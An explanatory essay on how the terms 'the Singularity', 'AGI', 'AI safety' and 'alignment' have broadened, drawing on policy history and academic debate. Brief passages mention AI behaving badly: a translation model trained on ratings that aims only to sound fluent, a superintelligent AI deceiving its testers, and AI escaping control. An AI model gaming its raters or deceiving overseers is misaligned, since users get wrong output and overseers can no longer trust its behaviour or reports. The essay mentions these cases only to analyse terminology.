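In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity". He wrote that humanity was past the event horizon and that takeoff had started, but that life so far was much less strange than one might have expected. He described the singularity as happening bit by bit, as people get used to each new wonder and then demand the next.

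Altman's essay combines all three of Yudkowsky's schools. The event horizon is Vinge's idea and the smooth curve is Kurzweil's. Altman also describes AI that helps researchers build better AI as an early form of self-improvement, which is Good's idea. He does not resolve the conflicts between the schools. He places humanity beyond the event horizon, yet he forecasts what will arrive in 2026 and 2027, including systems that produce new insights and robots that work in the real world. Readers can check those forecasts, but the word "singularity" does not help them do so.

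Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, went further in January 2026. When a software founder wrote on X that he had finished more personal coding projects over the Christmas break than in the previous ten years, Musk replied that we had entered the Singularity. It is unclear from the reply whether he meant that AI had begun to improve itself, that the future had become unpredictable, or simply that programmers were getting a great deal done.

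### Who blurred it?

"The Singularity" lost precision mostly because people used it to mean different things. Vinge recognized in 1993 that von Neumann had used the term differently than he did, and Kurzweil's book later introduced a mass audience to a third meaning. Researchers had no agreed narrow definition to broaden.

Popular and commercial use made the problem worse. Apocalyptism came from people who had read about the Singularity thirdhand, and the university had a commercial reason to apply a glamorous word to everything it taught. The institute was partly responsible too. According to *The Singularity Wars*, speakers at its Summit talked about whatever advanced technology interested them long before the university bought the event.

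The evidence that researchers widened the term is weaker. Kurzweil is the closest example, because he used Vinge's word for a more general transformation, though he was arguably returning to von Neumann's sense. Researchers who studied AI mostly narrowed their vocabulary, as Chalmers and Yudkowsky did. LessWrong, where Barnett made the comparison, also mainly uses "Singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion, according to its reference page, which lists several meanings. Counting how often each meaning appeared in books and newspapers over the years would give better evidence than these examples, and could show that widening by researchers mattered more than it seems to.

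Like "the Singularity", "AI risk" has had more than one meaning from early on, and companies could use it just as loosely. But the narrow, wide and all-harms meanings of "AI risk" roughly fit inside one another. All three include a technical accident that wipes out humanity, for example, so a listener who assumes the wrong meaning is mistaken about how wide a range of harms the speaker is including. The strong versions of the Singularity contradict one another, so confusing them means misunderstanding what the speaker believes will happen.

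"Singularity" is also a metaphor from mathematics and physics, and nobody could work out its meaning from the word alone. Outsiders who hear "AI risk" can tell that it concerns AI and something bad. The term is therefore less likely to lose all its meaning, though people may still use it for very minor harms.

Barnett's comparison is therefore good evidence that a term can become fashionable and unclear, but poor evidence that a wider definition would cause this. The scholars' remedy of using a more specific name for the intelligence explosion also fits Dai's proposal better than Barnett's.

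### AGI

"Artificial general intelligence" began as a contrast with "narrow" AI, such as a program that only plays chess. People have never agreed on how general or capable a system must be to qualify. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale of levels, on which a "competent" AGI matches at least the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an "exceptional" one matches the top 1%. Wood expects an AGI to have as much common sense and general knowledge as any human. He also describes the Singularity as the creation of AGI, which merges the two terms.

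The same system can meet one of these definitions but not another. An AI that equals an average accountant, lawyer and programmer but cannot lift a box would qualify as competent on Google DeepMind's scale. It might not meet OpenAI's definition, because much economically valuable work is physical and the definition requires outperforming people, not just equalling them. OpenAI's definition also doesn't specify whether "most" work means most jobs, hours or wages.

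Disagreement over what "AGI" means usually causes little more than tedious arguments, but in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, a good deal of money depended on it. Under the partnership, which began in 2019, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved it. Microsoft could therefore have lost access to the most valuable systems because of how OpenAI's board interpreted a disputed term.

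In December 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had privately agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI once it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. This test is easier to apply than the definition in OpenAI's charter, but it measures profitability rather than ability. A company might earn that much from a system that is worse than most people at most jobs, or earn nothing from a far better one because it gives the system away.

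The companies revised the agreement in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and Microsoft would keep rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the panel verified one. The panel let the companies settle a dispute over whether OpenAI had reached AGI without first agreeing on a perfect definition, and the longer rights made the outcome matter less.

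## Has "AI safety" been stretched too far?

"AI safety" better shows what happens when specialists widen a term than "the Singularity" does, because researchers had no agreed narrow definition of "the Singularity" to widen. "AI safety" is the name of the field that tries to prevent harm from AI, and at least one insider says people in the field broadened the term on purpose. Like "AI risk", it has both narrow and broad meanings. Someone who worries only about extinction and someone who worries about every harm from AI may both say they work on AI safety.

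### Two histories

Krueger, the insider who criticizes the division between accident and misuse, writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (2026) that people who feared AI could cause human extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. He believes they wanted to make their concern look more legitimate by putting it alongside ordinary engineering problems, such as how to stop self-driving cars from crashing. His example is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues about unintended harm of any severity from badly designed AI systems.

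Krueger thinks the effort partly succeeded. When he became a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, the other research director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher. People worried about extinction had promoted the longer phrase to undo the dilution of "AI safety", which had seemed useful a few years before. They had also tried "short-term safety" and "long-term safety", but Krueger disliked these terms because "long-term" implied that existential risk was far off. By 2026, he writes, many people were again using "AI safety" as shorthand for existential safety, although it also covered a wider set of concerns.

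This is one participant's recollection, and he presents the motive as his own view. If he is right, Barnett's fear has some basis, because specialists widened a term and then found that it no longer identified what they cared about most. But the term didn't become meaningless. Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that, until recently, "AI safety" had been the most common name for technical work on reducing existential risk. People who wanted a narrower meaning also got one by adding a word, much as Dai had recommended for "AI risk".

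Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gives nearly the opposite history. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024), she says that academic researchers first worked out what safe algorithmic systems required, that trust and safety teams at technology companies built on this, and that the work always defined safety broadly. In her view, the British institute then tried to narrow the term to technical problems with future advanced AI, so the American government's concern with teenagers' mental health, fraud against elderly people and the surveillance of workers was a return to the original meaning.

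There is some support for this. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) begins its section on "the vagueness of safety" by observing that safety has many definitions depending on context, and it treats safety as a political matter on which all affected people should have a say. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* notes that Nelson's blueprint dealt with discrimination under the heading of "safe and effective systems". Albergotti, however, reports that for most of the previous decade only a small group used the phrase "AI safety", and they used it to mean catastrophic risks. People who studied biased algorithms and surveillance thought they were working in entirely separate fields.

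Nelson is also probably wrong about how narrow the British institute was. Its own account of its work, which Fearnley and Habli quote, included biased outputs, systemic discrimination and AI's influence on democracy.

The two histories conflict less if one separates the phrase "AI safety" from the work it describes. Nelson describes research on making algorithms safe, much of which went by other names, while Krueger describes who used the phrase. By 2023 both groups were using it. In November of that year Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech to coincide with Britain's AI Safety Summit. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) quotes her call to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals. This is the all-harms reading of "AI risk", and it made "AI safety" equally broad. So the term became ambiguous when two communities began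 to share it, and it is hard to say that either took it from the other.

### Creep, but from where?

Fearnley and Habli trace the widening of "safety" in more detail, starting from safety science, the discipline behind international standards for electronic control systems and cars. Under its dominant definition, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm. The acceptable level of risk varies between industries. Only harm to human health, property or the environment counts, and harm to health mainly means death, injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma.

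They chose this baseline because many writers treat AI safety as an extension of safety science, industry and regulators already rely on that field's definition of "safety", and people in the field broadly agree on it.

From there, they argue, the word has crept horizontally to two new kinds of harm. One is systemic injustice, such as hiring software that keeps disadvantaging people of one race or AI-made propaganda that erodes trust in elections. The other is existential risk, which they count as new because it includes the loss of humanity's agency and capacity to create value, as well as physical harm. The word has also crept vertically, from trauma down to ordinary emotional wellbeing. Researchers now propose safety tests for whether a chatbot makes its users anxious or produces offensive language.

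Fearnley and Habli think much of this is due to the technology. The control system of an old nuclear power station followed fixed rules inside a closed plant, so engineers could list the ways it might fail. A chatbot can talk with a very large number of people, some of them vulnerable, and adapt to each one. It can also do kinds of damage that the older standards didn't need to cover.

They see two main benefits. People who consider many harms together may notice how these interact, or that reducing one makes another worse. The wider meaning may also improve safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If "safe" can refer to several kinds of harm, a developer has to specify which ones the argument covers and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. This is a good point about documents that a regulator will read closely,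 but it doesn't help with a press release, in which a company can call its product safe without specifying any harms.

One cost of a broader definition is conflict within the field. Some researchers think that adding social injustice overloads the discipline, while others who work on reliable systems don't want to be associated with the movements that focus on extinction. A broader definition also overlaps more with ethics and governance, which can make it unclear who is responsible for a problem. At worst, a company can present a general improvement in its model's abilities as progress on safety, a practice called "safetywashing". Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the benefits outweigh these costs, but they ask people to be explicit about which conception of safety they are using.

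Their history depends heavily on the baseline. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, two philosophers who favour a broad definition, say that the focus on catastrophe is as old as the phrase "AI safety" itself. Anyone who starts there will get a different list of additions:

| Harm | Starting from safety science | Starting from the early focus on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car kills a pedestrian | Original | Added, as a milder harm |
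| AI escapes control and ends civilization | Added, as a new kind of harm | Original |
| Hiring software discriminates by race | Added, as a new kind of harm | Added, as a new and milder harm |
| A chatbot makes a user anxious | Added, as a milder harm | Added, as a new and milder harm |

Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety, as well as earlier usage with later. Even on their own baseline, it is odd to call extinction a new kind of harm, since everyone dying is the most extreme harm to human health possible. Their description fits permanent disempowerment better, because people could lose control of their future while staying healthy.

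The paper is also a conceptual analysis. Its quotations from governments, campaigners and researchers show that some people use "safety" in each of these ways, but Fearnley and Habli did not measure how many do or whether the proportion has changed. Someone could accept every example and still doubt that the typical use of the term has changed much.

### Objections to the broad term

Yudkowsky told Albergotti that people need different names for the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" and the project of getting banks to make fair loans with AI. He argued that the problems are different, so it is usually wiser to think about them differently. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group long focused on existential risk from AI, similarly said that someone worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes. These are good reasons to use specific names, as Dai also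 wanted, but not to reserve the general name for one problem.

Yudkowsky also said that most people who work on AI bias had been scornful of extinction risk, and he guessed that they were broadening every term for efforts to prevent extinction in order to kill those efforts. He offered no evidence of such a plan. Krueger's account also casts a little doubt on it, because in that account the people worried about extinction broadened the terms first.

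In his own objection, Albergotti compares AI safety with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American agency that protects people from physical harm at work. He asks readers to imagine that the agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He argues that no agency or profession could do all of this well, so people should not put all of AI's effects under one term.

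The conclusion doesn't follow, because he has shown only that one organization should not do everything, and a word can cover the work of many organizations. "Public health" includes both vaccination and clean water, although different organizations provide them. The comparison is more persuasive when a government is about to create a single body with "AI safety" in its name, because officials may then use the term to decide the body's duties. This was a current concern when he wrote. According to Albergotti, the new American AI Safety Institute had a mandate that ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy to workforce skills.

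The philosopher John Tasioulas, who directs an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, came closest to Sartori's complaint about concepts that exclude nothing. In a reaction quoted by Fearnley and Habli, he thought the declaration that governments issued at the 2023 summit stretched safety beyond threats to life and limb to human rights, the United Nations' development goals and "pretty much all values under the sun". If "safe" came to mean "good in every respect", people could no longer call a system safe but unfair.

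Chen, who works at the research group Data & Society, belongs to the camp that the broad term was meant to include, but he objected to it. He worried that a call for "safe AI" would lead to audits, standards and reporting rules but leave in place the surveillance and the decline in workers' power that make AI profitable. He drew on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. The Truman administration promised Black Americans a right to safety from lawless violence, and by her account the result was a more modern and eventually much larger system of police and prisons, with little structural change. One precedent can't show that "AI safety" will go the same way, but Chen's article is evidence that people who fear extinction aren't the only ones who lose something when the term widens.

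### Reasons for breadth

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) argue that the prevailing technical agenda is inadequate and that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI together with the society that uses it, can limit the dangers of advanced AI. This is partly an argument about method, since a researcher could take a sociotechnical approach to extinction alone, as Kulveit and colleagues roughly did in their work on gradual disempowerment. Lazar and Nelson support a broad definition more directly by writing that making AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy.

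The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, wanted the British government to adopt an "expansive" definition of "AI safety". Its 2023 report on regulating AI listed accidents, misuse, structural harms and "upstream" harms such as poor working conditions for the people who help to build AI. The first three match causes that the wide reading of "AI risk" includes. But the report counts a discriminatory hiring algorithm as an accident, so its definition also covers harms much less severe than catastrophe.

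The fullest defence comes from Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety just in case it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They compare this with two narrower definitions, one limited to catastrophic harm from future systems and one limited to the methods of safety engineering. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

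1. A good definition of AI safety should explain what unites the field's central research, and it should help to reduce harm from AI.
2. The broad definition explains this unity better than any alternative.
3. A research community organized around the broad definition would reduce more harm than one organized around any alternative.
4. So the broad definition is the best one.

The first premise is reasonable for an academic field, which is what they are discussing. They point out that a field's boundaries affect who gets funding and whom politicians consult. For a term that also appears in newspapers and the names of government bodies, one might add a third purpose, which is to let listeners tell what a speaker means, because a definition that unifies a field could still mislead the public.

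To support the second premise, they observe that most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models. Techniques for understanding a model's internal workings, or for making it harder to manipulate, are useful against small harms as well as large ones. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training data contained both. They argue that it would be arbitrary to exclude such research on the grounds that the harm it prevents is not catastrophic.

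That is a strong objection to a definition that mentions only future catastrophes, but it is less clear that the broad definition is better than every other alternative. They don't examine a definition limited to severe harms from present or future systems, which would keep the research on bombs and current models while excluding minor harms, such as a chatbot annoying someone. The broad definition also classifies projects by their aim. They complain that, under the catastrophic definition, two papers could report similar experiments and only one would count, because only its authors linked the work to future systems. Under the broad definition, a paper written to prevent harm would count, but a nearly identical paper written out of curiosity would not.

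The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a community that ranks projects only by how much harm each can be expected to prevent, and chooses experts only by how much they know about preventing harm. They compare it with communities that rule out some projects in advance. The first community does better because Harding and Kirk-Giannini have stipulated that it chooses well. But a definition determines only which projects are eligible, so people who adopt it could still rank those projects badly.

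Suppose a pound spent on preventing catastrophes averts ten times as much expected harm as a pound spent on fixing biased hiring software, however much people spend on either. A community that defines AI risk broadly and ranks projects correctly will fund the work on catastrophes. If it splits its money evenly instead, it will avert only 55% as much harm as a community that funds nothing except work on catastrophes. If fixing hiring software were the better investment by the same factor, the even split would avert five and a half times as much harm as the narrow community. So the broad definition protects people against excluding the wrong thing, but it also lets them divide their money badly. Which danger is greater depends on how funders behave, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer no evidence about that.

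They do answer the worry that work on catastrophes would lose priority. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it deserved to, though they suspect it doesn't. A reader who thinks extinction is fairly likely will find this less reassuring than it is meant to be.

The comparison also leaves out other fields. If AI safety excluded biased lending, fairness specialists could still study it under another name with their own funding. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could answer that "AI safety" has become the label that gives people access to politicians, which was probably true when they wrote. But then the third premise depends on the label's prestige, which can disappear quickly.

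Their definition avoids Tasioulas' objection, which was to a declaration that stretched the word "safety" to include benefits as well as harms. It excludes research on whether those who control AI have legitimate power, on justice for people AI has already harmed, and on how AI could help people flourish. By Sartori's standard it is therefore a proper broadening, which explicitly drops the requirement of catastrophe but keeps the requirement of harm.

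### "Woke AI" and the renamed institutes

In March 2024 a committee that advises the White House held a panel on what AI safety should include. One attendee told Albergotti of a worry that the expanded term combined political matters, such as content moderation, with less political ones, such as preventing bioweapons, and that conservatives might therefore see AI safety as "woke AI". They had a recent example in Google's Gemini model, which had drawn America's founding fathers as Black.

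Krueger writes that the Trump administration and technology interests conflated AI safety with wokeness to dismiss widely held fears about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. This was easier because early safety work on language models had concentrated on racial and gender bias. But breadth alone doesn't explain the problem. Nelson's examples of fraud against elderly people and harm to teenagers' mental health also broaden the term, yet she said these issues had some support from both parties.

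In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). The same week, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said its work would not change.

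In a written statement ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on", and that other parts of the department dealt with bias. "Always" isn't quite right, since the institute had explicitly addressed social bias and the manipulation of public opinion and had invited grant applications on both, as Meyer (2025) points out in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Meyer it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms.

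Meyer also thought the institute no longer seemed concerned with AI running amok. Kyle contradicted this in his speech announcing the change, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. So "security" is also a broad term, covering risks from fraud to the loss of control over a superhuman machine. The clearest thing the change dropped was bias.

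The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security, and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also protect American companies from burdensome regulation by foreign governments.

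In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that CAISI was still testing the most advanced models, as it had under the previous administration, but had little influence on decisions and could no longer publish its assessments.

### Did breadth cause the renaming?

The best evidence that "AI safety" has been stretched too far comes from Kyle. He said in Munich that the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do, and immediately added that its staff were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. The minister seems to have thought the old name made the institute's work sound too broad, since he would have had no need to disown work on bias if "AI safety" had never included it.

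But Kyle's explanation does not account for the timing. The British institute had existed for more than a year under its old name, and it changed its name in the week that Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Meyer thought that Britain was following Trump, and Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) likewise describes a turn towards America's new priorities. Vance objected to caution, and said he had come to Paris to talk about "AI opportunity". A safety institute devoted entirely to extinction would probably not have pleased him more than one with a broader remit.

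Lutnick's list of demonstrable risks supports the same conclusion. All three of its examples are dangers that people could create by misusing AI, and it doesn't mention a system that escapes control. If "AI safety" had covered only technical accidents that could end civilization, the American institute would have been left with a remit that its new leaders found speculative. A month after the change, Carvao (2025) explained it as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation and speed.

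The administration has since renamed the technology too. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because official language should reflect the technology's promise and its "limitless opportunities", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This government is evidently willing to change a name because of its associations, since the reasons given have nothing to do with how much "artificial intelligence" covers.

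Other countries have kept the term despite its breadth. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) still refers to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and Australia has an AI Safety Institute too. This suggests that breadth alone doesn't make the name unusable. These governments may have kept it because they were under less pressure from Washington, or less worried about seeming to police speech.

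The breadth of "AI safety" therefore probably made the term easier to attack and gave Kyle a convenient reason to drop it, but the change of government in Washington better explains the timing of both name changes. The British case is less certain because Kyle's public statements fit either account. Internal correspondence from early 2025 could show whether officials worried more about what "safety" covered or about how it sounded to the Americans.

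## Did the narrower term "alignment" keep its meaning?

Barnett hoped that a narrow definition would keep "AI risk" from becoming a buzzword. "Alignment" is a test of this, because researchers adopted it as a narrower term than "AI safety", to refer to the technical problem of building an AI system whose goals fit what people want. Twelve years later, a leading AI conference invites papers under the heading "AI Alignment" on how AI affects labour and institutions.

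### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

MIRI originally called the problem "Friendly AI", which it defined in 2001 as the study of how to make AI systems that plan and act in the real world beneficial rather than harmful to people. The definition allowed any method, but the word "friendly" made it sound as if the only task were to give a machine good values. By 2014 MIRI wanted a more neutral name, and so did Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI. Neither liked Bostrom's term, "the control problem".

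Someone at MIRI later wrote online that Russell had suggested the term "the alignment problem" in conversation, that MIRI liked it, and that both then started using it in public. The writer relied partly on a brief talk with Yudkowsky and told readers to treat the story with caution, because Nate Soares, also of MIRI, remembered things somewhat differently.

Russell was using such language by 2014. In a comment that year, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute reproduced on its website, he warned that a machine's goals may not be "perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". Writing for Edge, a website that publishes short essays by scientists, he gave the example of a household robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning. The robot learns when its owner values coffee so that it can help, without coming to want coffee.

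The MIRI account adds that Russell and MIRI understood "Friendly AI" differently. Russell had in mind an AI with good goals that defers to people. MIRI cared about good behaviour however engineers achieved it, including by locking the system in a secure computer or keeping it too ignorant of people to deceive them. This disagreement carried over to the new name, "alignment", which was therefore ambiguous almost from the start. MIRI had also wanted a "generic and low-content" word, though such a word is poorly suited to keeping a narrow meaning.

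### Christiano's definition

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems on human feedback, proposed a much narrower definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018). Under it, an AI system A is aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Suppose A buys apples for H because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. A is still aligned, because it was trying to get what H wanted. The definition concerns A's motives and not its knowledge or ability, so an aligned AI can misunderstand instructions, overlook side effects or make moral mistakes. The definition also excludes methods, such as the secure computer, for coping with an AI that has bad motives.

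Value alignment is more demanding, because the system has to act on the right values even when nobody has told it what to do. It also raises the question of whose values are right. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem* argued that nobody could ever prove an AI aligned with human beings, because "human being", like "baldness", has no mathematical definition. This objection is weak, because the difficulty doesn't come from borderline cases of "human being". The commenter made a better argument that people's values conflict, so an AI cannot be aligned with all of them at once.

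Christiano's definition avoids some of this by specifying an operator, H, but it is still vague, and he himself called it "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what it means for an AI system to try to do something, since it may not be trying to achieve the objective that engineers trained it on. He thought "what H wants" was even more problematic.

In the discussion that followed, a critic objected that MIRI had used "alignment" before Christiano did, and more broadly. Yudkowsky's definition covered research on how to develop advanced AI so that running it leads to good outcomes. Christiano replied that this would include almost everything, since a system that predicts the world more accurately also tends to produce better outcomes. He thought people who accepted so broad a definition could not complain if "alignment" came to mean anything at all. MIRI's side favored the broad definition because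 it feared that researchers using a narrow one would neglect useful techniques that fell outside it.

The critic also thought that the narrow definition made other problems, such as helping people understand their own values, seem less important. Christiano agreed that it is bad to use a definition to set research priorities, and regretted having described the excluded problems as less urgent. This part of the dispute fits Kitsik's theory that arguments about broadening a term are often about attention and money.

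Carroll's *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (2018) reviewed the literature at the end of that year and found no "unique accepted definition" of alignment. Christiano eventually qualified the term, specifying in an interview with Filan for the podcast AXRP (2021) that he meant "intent alignment".

### How language models changed the word

Many AI researchers at first considered it silly to talk about a machine's goals. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (Krueger, 2026) says this changed with GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. Its developers had trained it only to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it didn't follow instructions. GPT-3 could translate, but people had to trick it into doing so. To get the French for "apple", for example, a user could type a list of fruits with their French names, put "apple" last, and leave its translation blank.

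Engineers then used alignment techniques to make such models act as if they wanted to follow instructions, which turned them into products anyone could use. A problem that most of the field had dismissed very quickly became central to it. But according to Krueger, researchers began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want, when it had previously meant getting them to *want* to do what people want.

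The difference is easiest to see when a model fails because it isn't capable enough. Suppose a woman asks a small model on her phone to translate a letter to her grandmother into Welsh. The model was trained on little Welsh. It does its best but confuses two verbs, so the letter says the woman has lost her house when in fact she has sold it.

The model is aligned on Christiano's definition, like the assistant with the apples, but misaligned on the newer usage, because it did not do what she wanted. It also counts as value-aligned, since confusing two verbs doesn't show that its values differ from hers. Christiano's definition and value alignment could give different answers if she were trying to swindle her grandmother, because a model trying to do what she wanted would help, while one with better values than hers would not. On Yudkowsky's broad definition the bad outcome counts against the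 model, although he was thinking of far more advanced systems.

Now suppose the model knows Welsh well, but the company trained it on ratings from people who don't, and it learned to aim for whatever sounds fluent.

| What the model does | Is it trying to do what she wants? | Does it do what she wants? |
|---|---|---|
| Knows little Welsh, tries its best and makes the mistake | Yes | No |
| Knows Welsh, aims only to sound fluent and makes the same mistake | No | No |
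| Knows Welsh, aims only to sound fluent and happens to get the letter right | No | Yes |

The woman would see the same letter in the first two cases, but the company would need more Welsh text to fix one and better raters to fix the other. The last case is the kind that worried the people who introduced the term, because such a system behaves well only as long as doing so serves its own goal. The newer usage therefore broadened "alignment" to include failures of ability, but also narrowed it to exclude bad motives that haven't yet led to bad behaviour. This usage probably caught on because checking a translation is much easier than checking what a model is trying to do.

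Even the longer term, "intent alignment", has been used in more than one sense. Krueger says it means that "the AI behaves as intended". The model that knows little Welsh fits Christiano's definition but not Krueger's.

### Krueger's list of confusions

Krueger lists five mistakes people make because "alignment" has so many uses, and says that all of them make the situation seem better than it is. Each can have that effect, but most can also make the situation seem worse.

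| Confusion | How it could make things look too good | How it could make things look too bad |
|---|---|---|
| Merging alignment with assurance, which means showing that a system is aligned | A model that seems aligned to its makers passes for one that they have shown to be aligned | People conclude that a model is misaligned because nobody can prove otherwise |
| Treating alignment as all-or-nothing | "Aligned" hides a model's occasional failures | A single lapse makes a model "misaligned" |
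| Confusing tools that behave as intended with agents that people could trust to run things | Success with obedient tools passes for a reason to hand over control | People assume that a translation app needs a full understanding of human values |
| Suggesting that current techniques will work on superintelligent AI | People overlook that such an AI might deceive its testers, or that other AIs might have designed it very differently | None |
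| Equating alignment with avoiding catastrophe | People forget about coups and gradual disempowerment, which obedient AI could make possible | People think that disaster is certain unless researchers solve alignment |

In most of these cases, people confuse a modest meaning of the word with an ambitious one. If a company announces that its model is aligned, meaning that it usually follows instructions, listeners may wrongly infer that somebody has shown it to be trustworthy. The confusion can also make models seem worse than they are. When a critic says that no model is aligned, meaning that none is perfect, listeners may think that every model is working against its users.

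In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts the problem as solved if people build superintelligent AI agents and become able to use their main abilities safely and gain the main benefits, all without losing control. This doesn't require the agents to have perfect motives. Pessimists who treat alignment as all-or-nothing can wrongly assume that it does, and so think the task harder than it may be.

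Carlsmith also describes ways to escape disaster without solving alignment. People could avoid the problem by not building superintelligent agents, or handle it by using them only for limited tasks such as mathematics. Anyone who equates alignment with avoiding catastrophe is likely to miss these options. But the essay also supports Krueger, because Carlsmith accepts that even if people solved the problem, a totalitarian regime could put the obedient AI to terrible use.

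So Krueger's "all" is too strong as a claim about the word, though it is more plausible as a claim about how people use it. Companies that sell AI have a good reason to announce that their models are aligned, and he says they haven't justified those claims. But he doesn't count how often people err in each direction, and people who warn about AI also use the word constantly, mostly to say that something is not aligned.

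### What counts as alignment now

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs one of the field's largest conferences and gives alignment its own track. For the 2026 conference, known as AAAI-26, AAAI (2025) invited papers on eight topics. Some of these, such as how to supervise increasingly capable systems, are close to the original problem. Others are not:

- Robustness includes cases in which a malicious person tries to misuse the system.
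- Governance covers policies to spread AI's benefits widely and its risks fairly.
- Participation asks how affected communities can help to choose the values that AI systems should follow.

The track includes misuse, social causes and the choice of values, all of which Christiano's definition leaves out. It therefore covers much the same causes as the broad definition of "AI risk", but the harm doesn't have to be existential.

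The scope is still growing. AAAI had listed the same eight topics a year earlier, but AAAI (2026) lists ten for the 2027 conference, and the number of keywords has risen from 12 to 22. The additions include people's emotional reliance on AI and the combined effects of many AI systems on institutions and labour. "Auditing and Assurance" now has its own keyword, which separates it from the rest as Krueger would like, though it is still listed under alignment.

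Organizers write calls for papers broadly to attract submissions, so a call doesn't show what researchers mean by "alignment" among themselves. But the accepted papers are also varied. dblp's *40th AAAI 2026* (2026), an index of the proceedings, lists a paper on explainable AI alongside one on making language models more aware of risk. In the same proceedings, Singh writes in *Scaling Up AI Alignment* that society's long-term benefit depends on AI *development* aligning with human goals and values. This is a different idea from Christiano's, because engineers can't train "development" to try to do anything.

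The AAAI-26 call caught the attention of the linguist Mark Liberman, who had recently advised a project called "Aligning Research to Impact Autism". His Language Log post *Alignment* (2025) describes "alignment" as an old word that has been gaining broader uses for decades. In his rough search counts, it was about a tenth as common as "results" in the early 1970s, well ahead of it by 2010–2014, and about half as common in 2020–2024. The word therefore became fashionable before the boom in language models. People were also already using it to sound agreeable when AI researchers chose it. One reader who works in technology recalled raising a concern with a manager, who answered, "I am totally aligned with you".

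People outside the field have noticed the term's vagueness. A call for papers from the American Academy of Religion, *Co-Sponsorship In-person November Annual Meeting 2026*, describes "alignment" as a "key buzzword" and aligning AI with human values as an "admirable (if vague)" goal. Its main objection, though, is that an AI can only ever be aligned with particular people's values, presumably those of a powerful minority.

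### The treadmill

Soares once wrote that he preferred "alignment" to "safety", but that "alignment" was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and he might soon need another word. On a semantic treadmill, people replace a word because its meaning or associations have changed, and then the same thing happens to the replacement. Krueger met a researcher who said, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

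Some people tried to avoid further dilution by using a deliberately awkward word, "notkilleveryoneism". A post published by MIRI (2023) refers to a kind of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem", as if the two words meant the same. The new word is hard to dilute because companies are unlikely to use it to advertise their chatbots. But like Muehlhauser's "AI-caused extinction", it specifies an outcome rather than a cause. Taken literally, it includes preventing terrorists from using AI to end humanity, which alignment in Christiano's sense does not. Treating the two as synonyms is therefore the last confusion on Krueger's list.

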